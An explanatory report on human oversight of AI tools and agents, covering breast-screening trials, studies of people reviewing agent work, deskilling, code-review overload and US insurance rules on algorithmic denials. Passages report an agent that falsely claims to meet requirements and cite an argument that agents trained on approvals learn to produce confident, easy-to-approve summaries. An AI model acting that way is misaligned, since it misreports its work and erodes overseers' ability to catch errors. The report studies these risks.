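The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. The interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless reports "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but these numbers are small (38 against 48 large ones, for example).

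Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Gommers and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Chance aside, the other 65 either would have appeared later or were overdiagnosed. Some evidence favours earlier detection, since 53 of the 76 were invasive (able to spread) and the least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. Later screening rounds would have to confirm this.

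The results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman took part. The last women joined in December 2022, and the researchers then needed two years of follow-up and about six more months for diagnoses to reach the cancer registry.

Until then, the trial had to rely on cancer detection rates to check safety. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a check of the first 80,033 women, which required the AI group to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000. The AI group had 6.1, so the trial continued. But standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000, so the AI group could have had a detection rate about 40% lower than that and still passed. The final results come from version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so a programme that installs a newer version has to assume that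 it is at least as good.

### Germany's study in everyday practice

The German PRAIM study kept both human readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose whether to use an AI program called Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the program.

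The Vara program tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The alert appeared only after the radiologist's own reading, so it could not influence the first judgement.

The safety net covered 3,959 examinations in the AI group, and radiologists saw alerts for 2,233 of them. They had already found most of the others suspicious or were using the ordinary software. They changed their assessment after 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.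 Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts involved cancer.

Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups were not comparable. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because their usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the comparison group contained more suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues learned this from user feedback during data collection and changed their analysis.

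The study estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI on an examination with a given tag, and weighted the examinations so that those with a likelihood near 50% counted most overall. Suppose a pair used the AI for 90 out of 100 examinations tagged "normal". Each of the 90 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 10 counts as 0.9, so both groups have a total weight of 9.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
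|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the gain in detection, to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Several other statistical methods gave similar results. Still, weighting can correct only for differences the researchers recorded. If radiologists tended to use the AI when they were fresh and the other software when they were tired, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of their alertness to the AI. A check that should have found no effect gave an estimate of 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several points remains possible. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

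PRAIM shows how people use such a tool outside a controlled trial, with many radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. A trial with strict rules might never have revealed that radiologists switch programs halfway through their work.

The study's evidence for dropping a human reading is much weaker. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. The calculation can include only cancers that somebody found. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal". In the comparison group, where radiologists were not using the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, nearly twice the rate. The numbers are small and the groups differed, but one possible explanation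 is that the tag made radiologists less careful.

PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, of which about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval included zero. Only data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and on later rounds can show how much of the gain helped patients. Eisemann and colleagues expected this to take two to three years of follow-up.

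### Who decided and who was responsible

| Decision | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| How many people read the images | The software, by a fixed rule | Always two |
| First reading | A radiologist | A radiologist |
| Second reading | A radiologist, for about 8% of women | A radiologist |
| Consensus discussion | Radiologists | Radiologists |
| Recall | Radiologists | Radiologists |

Radiologists kept the final decision on every woman in both studies. In MASAI, however, one radiologist usually made a judgement that two had previously shared. If she misses a cancer in an examination that scored 4, the error is hers, but a second reader might have caught it, and there was no second reader because of the software's score. The screening programme chose to assign readers by score, so it should answer for the missing reading. Neither study settles how a court would divide the liability, and Eisemann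 and colleagues call for an assessment of the legal implications before AI replaces human double reading. Alexander Katalinic, PRAIM's senior author, already considers it justifiable to give up human double reading when AI is used, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope.

### What screening authorities have decided

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest adding AI to double reading but advise against replacing double reading with a single reading supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The Commission dates the meeting that decided them to July 2023, a month before the first MASAI results. MASAI's method falls between these two approaches, because it kept a second reader only for the riskiest examinations.

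AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian medical societies have since recommended that kind of triage. But their non-binding guidelines advise against using AI as the second reader for everyone. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the triage recommendation as a first in Europe. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University.

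England is testing AI-supported reading in a £10 million trial called EDITH, which began in November and will include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026) reports that at least one radiologist will read every image, and that the National Health Service will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026).

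Each country has good reasons to test the software again. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from English screening services, and the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which had later appeared between screening rounds. When the researchers connected the system to 12 working sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones. The 25% also doesn't predict how many interval cancers the AI would prevent, because radiologists may dismiss a correct warning.

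### From mammograms to agents

Transpara and Vara do far less than the bank's agent. They receive the same kind of images every time and return a score, a tag or a mark. They don't choose tools, write to customers or change records, so they have fewer ways to go wrong. A radiologist can also look at the same images, while an analyst who receives only an agent's summary can't see the information it was based on. MASAI's low error rates are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform.

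The design of the trial does carry over. A bank could randomly assign new customers to two analysts or to one analyst with an agent, and then compare the final results. The equivalent of an interval cancer would be an accepted customer who turned out, before the next scheduled review, to be under sanctions or laundering money. Counting these customers would include mistakes that neither the agent nor the analyst noticed, which don't show up in their own records.

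But few banks could run such a test well. MASAI needed about 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in an event that affects fewer than two in 1,000, and serious failures in customer checks may be just as rare. A smaller bank would have to rely mainly on analysts' grades, which arrive sooner but miss whatever the analysts miss. It could still keep a random group of files under the old arrangement for comparison when the late failures appear. The delay is a bigger problem with agents than with Transpara, which stayed on one version throughout the trial. A bank that updates its agent every few months would get its results long after it had replaced the version it tested.

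## How well people find and repair an agent's errors

A bank that gives an analyst a step the agent does poorly, or asks her to review the agent's work, assumes that a person makes the step reliable. She may have to do three things: notice an error, find its cause, and do the step correctly. An analyst who rates every customer herself only has to do the step correctly. When the agent escalates a file, it has already detected a problem, but the analyst may still have to find the cause. An analyst who reviews finished ratings has to do all three.

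In the earlier example, the analyst spotted all 20 errors in 100 ratings and redid them with 95% accuracy, which left 99 ratings correct. If she notices only 12 of the errors, the total is about 91. If three of those 12 came from a faulty ownership record that she doesn't correct before redoing the ratings, the total is about 89. If she did all 100 ratings herself, 95 would be correct.

### Finding errors in an agent's record

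Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows the user its plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway.

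The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People saw each type of summary on different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in task difficulty. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a page.

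For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
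| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more errors. Its small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. People worked faster with the new display, but they were more confident about the errors they missed (4.82) than about those they caught (4.23). The checklist may have contributed to this, because it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. With so few participants, these differences are uncertain, but a bank can't assume that a more convenient display makes reviewers more accurate.

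### Comparing the output with the process

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a diagram. Their software turns the record of a finished task into a diagram of connected steps. Users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs, or run it again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished work in 46 sessions. They judged the work correctly in 15 of the 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of the 23 without it.

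| Error | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the stored customer reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

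The diagram seemed to help most when the error changed the structure of the process, such as a missing branch for non-fiction books. In the bank's workflow, a skipped sanctions search would leave a similar gap. If the agent misjudged a customer's risk, the diagram would show no gap because it would still contain every step.

How people reviewed the work also mattered. Some cross-checked it by comparing sources, such as the output and the instructions, or by rerunning a step and comparing the results.

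| What people checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the researchers could observe | 0 of 3 |
| The output only | 1 of 10 |
| The diagram only | 0 of 2 |
| The output and the diagram, without cross-checks | 4 of 8 |
| The output, with cross-checks but no diagram | 6 of 10 |
| The output and the diagram, with cross-checks | 11 of 13 |

People who looked only at the output often confirmed that it was there without checking whether it was correct. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet and assumed the agent had succeeded.

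The table does not prove that cross-checking caused the better judgements. Participants chose how to review, and those who had already seen something odd had more reason to compare sources. Every run also contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The bank's own test should also include files without errors, to measure how often its reviewers reject good work.

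Both studies provide better evidence about noticing errors than about repairing them. Wu and colleagues' participants went on to a related task that did not require them to repair the original error. They completed it in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the earlier tests of models that resumed failed runs, even the strongest usually failed to recover when told where the error was, and neither user study shows whether people would do better.

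### When checking isn't worth the worker's time

One common explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that errors can get through without any such bias. In their mathematical model, a worker chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it to AI and checking the result, and delegating it without a check. If she delegates, the chance of a correct result is:

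a + (1 − a) × f × w

Here a is the AI's success rate, f is the share of its errors that the worker catches, and w is her success rate when she redoes the task. More effort raises f but takes more of her time. The institution loses more than she does when a result is wrong.

Suppose an analyst takes 10 minutes to produce a risk rating by hand and gets 95% right. The agent gets 80% right and takes none of her time. Checking a rating takes her 4 minutes, plus 10 more if she finds an error and redoes the work. A wrong rating causes her complaints and extra work equivalent to 40 minutes, and causes the bank a loss equivalent to 200 minutes. The bank also pays for her time.

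| Choice | Wrong ratings | Average cost to the analyst | Average cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 5% | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Delegate without checking | 20% | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Delegate and check, catching 80% of errors | 4.8% | 7.5 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Delegate and check, catching 40% of errors | 12.4% | 9.8 minutes | 29.6 minutes |

An analyst who can catch 80% of the agent's errors will check its ratings, which benefits both her and the bank. An analyst who can catch only 40% will pass the ratings on unchecked, which is the best option for her and the worst for the bank. The bank would prefer her to do the ratings by hand.

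A more accurate agent can make the results worse. If the agent got 69% right, the weaker checker would still do the ratings by hand and get 5% wrong. At 71%, she would delegate them all without checking, and 29% would be wrong. In the basic model, the switch is abrupt because each additional task she delegates brings her the same gain or loss, so she delegates all or none. Huang and colleagues find that the switch becomes gradual if the net gain from each additional task shrinks as she delegates more.

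In the model, the weaker checker would go back to working by hand if her loss from a wrong rating were equivalent to 75 minutes instead of 40. If the institution instead rewarded checking that it could observe, checked delegation would become more common. In practice, however, a bank may see only how long a file was open, and rewarding that could encourage analysts to leave files open without reading them.

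Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician who read chest X-rays to show how an institution could estimate the model's quantities. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 17 of 38 cases and took an average of 173 seconds. With AI, the clinician got every finding right in 15 cases and took an average of 117 seconds. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. A difference of two cases does not show that the AI made the clinician worse, and Huang and colleagues don't present the example as a test of their theory.

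### Taking over and keeping the skill

A person who takes over a step also needs to know what is going on. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but made performance worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

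This favours letting the analyst choose the risk rating. If the agent chooses it and she only approves it, she may be less prepared to take over. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, so the bank should test both arrangements on its own files.

Lack of practice may also erode the skill itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas. These are growths that can become cancerous. The doctors' four clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious areas, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

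The AI may not be the cause. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors who used AI for a period. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period.

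| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The trial does not rule out a loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, slightly smaller than the six-point fall in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also tested the doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Any loss may therefore fade once people work unaided again. An analyst who rates only the files her agent escalates is in the same position as the Polish doctors, since the agent still handles her other files.

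*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The doctors in both countries still did every examination themselves. An analyst who stops rating customers gets much less practice than they did, so these results may understate the risk to her skill.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. An agent produces more information than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts to approve without paying attention. The user also does less of the work and loses the skill needed to judge it. If developers then treat approvals as evidence of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens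 oversight further.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper describes the training loop as possible but doesn't measure it, and the colonoscopy results don't settle whether skill declines. The user studies more strongly support a narrower point, that a person's approval is poor evidence that the work is right.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent acts and relies on its user to authorise each step of an unfolding plan. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but warn that they can increase misplaced trust. The new display for Magentic-UI, for example, made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

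The best reply is that an organisation can design the reviewer's job to prevent much of this decline. Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose many ways to do so, and the bank could adopt several:

- It can ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, let software check the rest, and present related actions together.
- The analyst can record her own rating before she sees the agent's, so that its answer does not influence hers. The German screening software used the same order. This takes as long as doing the rating by hand, so the bank would have to limit it to a sample of files.
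- She can regularly rate some files without the agent, which keeps her in practice and shows whether she still gets 95% right.
- The bank can plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many she catches.

The bank can measure noticing directly by planting errors. If she catches 12 of 20, her rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 39% to 78%. The bank should use mistakes the agent has really made, such as invented owners, because obvious spelling errors would inflate her rate. It must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the file. To measure the other two jobs, the bank can ask her to identify the faulty step and correct the result.

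Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving analysts a break, a different task or retraining when they miss errors. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, which could warn of very fast sign-offs like those seen in US insurance denials. But such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and if managers use the data to judge staff, analysts may reject too many files to avoid missing a planted error. These measures also have little value if the bank still rewards analysts for the number of files they approve. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the measures together, so the bank would have to test whether they improve its own reviews.

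### When agents produce more than people can review

Even a well-designed review fails if reviewers don't have time for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached that goal, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

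| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed changes because the total also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, there were later 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with written human comments rose only from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved twice as many without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful review, so these figures do not prove that reviewers became careless.

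The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so this measure excludes hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may see smaller increases in output.

Code reviews in public AI projects show a similar but less certain pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found that changes with traces of AI were a median of 8.1 points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest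 that developers turn to AI for reviews because the number of changes is growing, rather than the other way round.

When the bank's analysts fall behind, they can glance at every file or review some of them thoroughly. Huang and colleagues assume in their basic model that the first minutes of checking find the most errors, which favours glancing at every file. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that reviewing some files thoroughly is better. People who checked only the output judged correctly in 10% of sessions, compared with 74% for those who cross-checked. If those rates held at the bank, thorough reviews would catch more errors per hour, provided each took less than about seven times as long as a glance. The analysts would catch still more by choosing the files most likely to be wrong.

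Some files still go unreviewed. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and monitoring what people no longer see. For the bank, a tested release rule could determine which ratings can skip review. If no rule meets the bank's error tolerance, the remaining files have to wait, and the bank has to limit the agent's output to what its analysts can check.

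## US health insurance: denials reserved for clinicians

Many US health insurers must have a qualified clinician decide or review any refusal to cover treatment on medical grounds, however accurate their software is. Such rules apply in California, several other states and a federal pilot programme, where software may still help process requests. A bank, by contrast, can return risk ratings to its AI agent once tests show that the agent does them well enough.

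### Which step each rule reserves

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs how health plans and disability insurers use software in these reviews. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) is a six-year pilot that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began in six states in January 2026. It applies to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or disabled. The pilot covers 13 groups of services, such as steroid injections for back pain, and CMS hired six technology companies to review the prior authorisation requests.

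The table follows the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) for the law and CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) for the pilot.

| Step | California | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request and medical records | Staff or software | Staff or software |
| Compare them with the coverage criteria | Software may assist | Software may do it |
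| Approve | Plan staff may approve | Software may approve alone |
| Refuse on medical grounds | Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal |
| Reconsider | Appeal | Unlimited new requests, with a clinician-to-clinician discussion if the doctor wants one; appeal if Medicare denies the claim |

California requires a clinician to make the decision to deny a request. WISeR's wording lets software propose a denial for a clinician to verify, which is a different task from making the decision and may be easier to do badly. It is less clear whether California lets software approve a request on its own. Tobey, Birrane and Kopans (2024), in *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, read the law as barring AI from making any decision about medical necessity, which could include some approvals.

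### Two errors with different costs

The usual reason for this division is that a wrong approval wastes money, while a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's escalation formula shows how this difference could affect when software should decide alone. Suppose a clinician's review costs $30, a wrong approval wastes $1,500, and a wrong refusal does harm equivalent to $30,000. Software should then approve without review if it is at least 98% likely to be right, but refuse without review only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. The laws require a clinician for every refusal, however likely the software is to be right.

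Wrong approvals can also hurt patients, because unnecessary surgery carries risks. CMS gives this as a reason for prior authorisation. It also limited the pilot to services that are usually not urgent, so that a delay would do less harm. But EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found cancer treatment and air ambulances listed as possible additions in a planning document.

The rule makes approval the safe choice when software isn't ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request until it had built its system's missing functions. That plan would have protected patients from incorrect denials but would not have detected any waste.

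WISeR's safeguard doesn't cover delay. A patient whose request goes unanswered gets no treatment, but no clinician has to review the case because nobody has denied the request. EFF reports that one request waited 83 days, compared with CMS's target of 72 hours. California's law bars software from delaying or refusing care on medical grounds, but a backlog can also build up because an insurer has too few clinicians.

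### The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

The California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) links SB 1120, which the association sponsored, to news reports about insurers' algorithms. Two companies attracted most of the attention.

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx checked each treatment against a list of those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. Patients had already received the care, so the immediate harm was usually a bill rather than a missed treatment. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for paying doctors faster, that it did not use AI and that the reporting misrepresented it. Patients sued in federal court in California.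 In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without finding that the allegations were true.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that reviews coverage requests on behalf of Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the estimates to override doctors and cut off care, although it knew that 90% of the estimates were wrong. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that its medical staff follow Medicare's criteria.

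In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Potter reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) that the company has since had to hand over internal information. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

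The 90% figure covers only refusals that patients challenged, so it isn't the program's error rate over all patients. Better data come from the US health department's inspector general, whose report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. The insurers refused 12% of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. NaviHealth refused 14% of requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. The naviHealth figures describe its whole process, so they don't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

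Of 1,000 requests at these rates, the insurers would refuse 120. About 22 of those refusals would be appealed and 21 reversed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the refusals were wrong, and the share could be higher because nobody re-examined the other 98. Even the 17% is uncertain, because some reversals may not have corrected mistakes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* points out that an insurer may give way on appeal to avoid an independent review, where losing would hurt its public quality rating. Reversal rates also vary by service. The inspector general's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, gives a rate of 36% for long-term hospitals.

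Both controversies arose where the law already reserved denials for clinicians. California had such a rule long before SB 1120, and federal rules require a physician or other suitable professional to review denials on medical grounds in Medicare Advantage. These rules did not guarantee that a clinician would examine each case.

### What SB 1120 added, and the laws that followed

SB 1120 extends California's older rule to software. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its output only on data about groups of patients. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* also lists disclosure and audit duties. The state Senate passed the bill 37 to 0.

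At least four other states passed comparable laws in 2025, all of which are now in force.

| State and law | Rule | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 815 | Software may not make a refusal, wholly or partly | September 2025 |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | Software may not be the sole basis of a medical refusal | January 2026 |
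| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must review each medical refusal and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer might comply by having a doctor sign a refusal that software recommended. In Arizona, the doctor may not rely solely on the recommendation. The Texas rule could be stricter still, because using a risk score that contributes to a refusal might count as "partly" making the refusal by software.

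None of these laws exempts an insurer that shows its software denies coverage more accurately than its doctors do. They also leave out many patients. Federal law exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules, so SB 1120 would not have applied to the patients in the nH Predict case.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of what it saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. EFF puts the maximum share at 20%.

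Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $2,000 and the company's share is 20%. A refusal that stands earns the company $400, and an approval earns it nothing. The company loses the $400 if the doctor wins on a new request or an appeal, but keeps it if nobody challenges a mistaken refusal.

CMS built in several restraints. It audits decisions, can end a company's participation, and pays at most once for repeated refusals of the same service for a patient within 120 days. The companies must also process new requests at their own expense, according to an FAQ on the Warren County, New Jersey, website. But EFF found in the released records that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. In the example, that would leave at least $360 for each refusal that stands.

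CMS argues that the savings are worth pursuing, citing estimates that about a quarter of US health spending is waste and that traditional Medicare spent $1.9–5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. An earlier pilot of prior authorisation for scheduled ambulance journeys did not increase emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. To support automation, CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer that processed 88% of hip and knee requests in real time. That figure measures speed, not accuracy, but fast approvals are the main benefit patients could expect from software that can't deny their requests. Insurers seem to agree that AI has potential. In a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, also cited by CMS, 92% were using AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it.

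### WISeR's first year

The launch did not deliver that speed. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix, in Washington state, had sent blank or incomplete ones, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals. Innovaccer's portal opened late. Genzeon accepted responsibility, while Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults had not affected clinical review. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

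CMS had not published comprehensive results by June, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), so most figures come from partial records. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* gives approval rates for Texas of about 62% at first and 84% after physicians' review. If both rates cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that had not passed the first stage. Those 22 would have been refused if the physicians had signed the proposed refusals. The first stage would also have been a poor guide to which requests should be refused.

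Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and almost 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly (Levin-Scherz, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, 2026), so a general fall in medical care is an unlikely explanation. The study does not show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, or how many were refused rather than never requested because of the paperwork.

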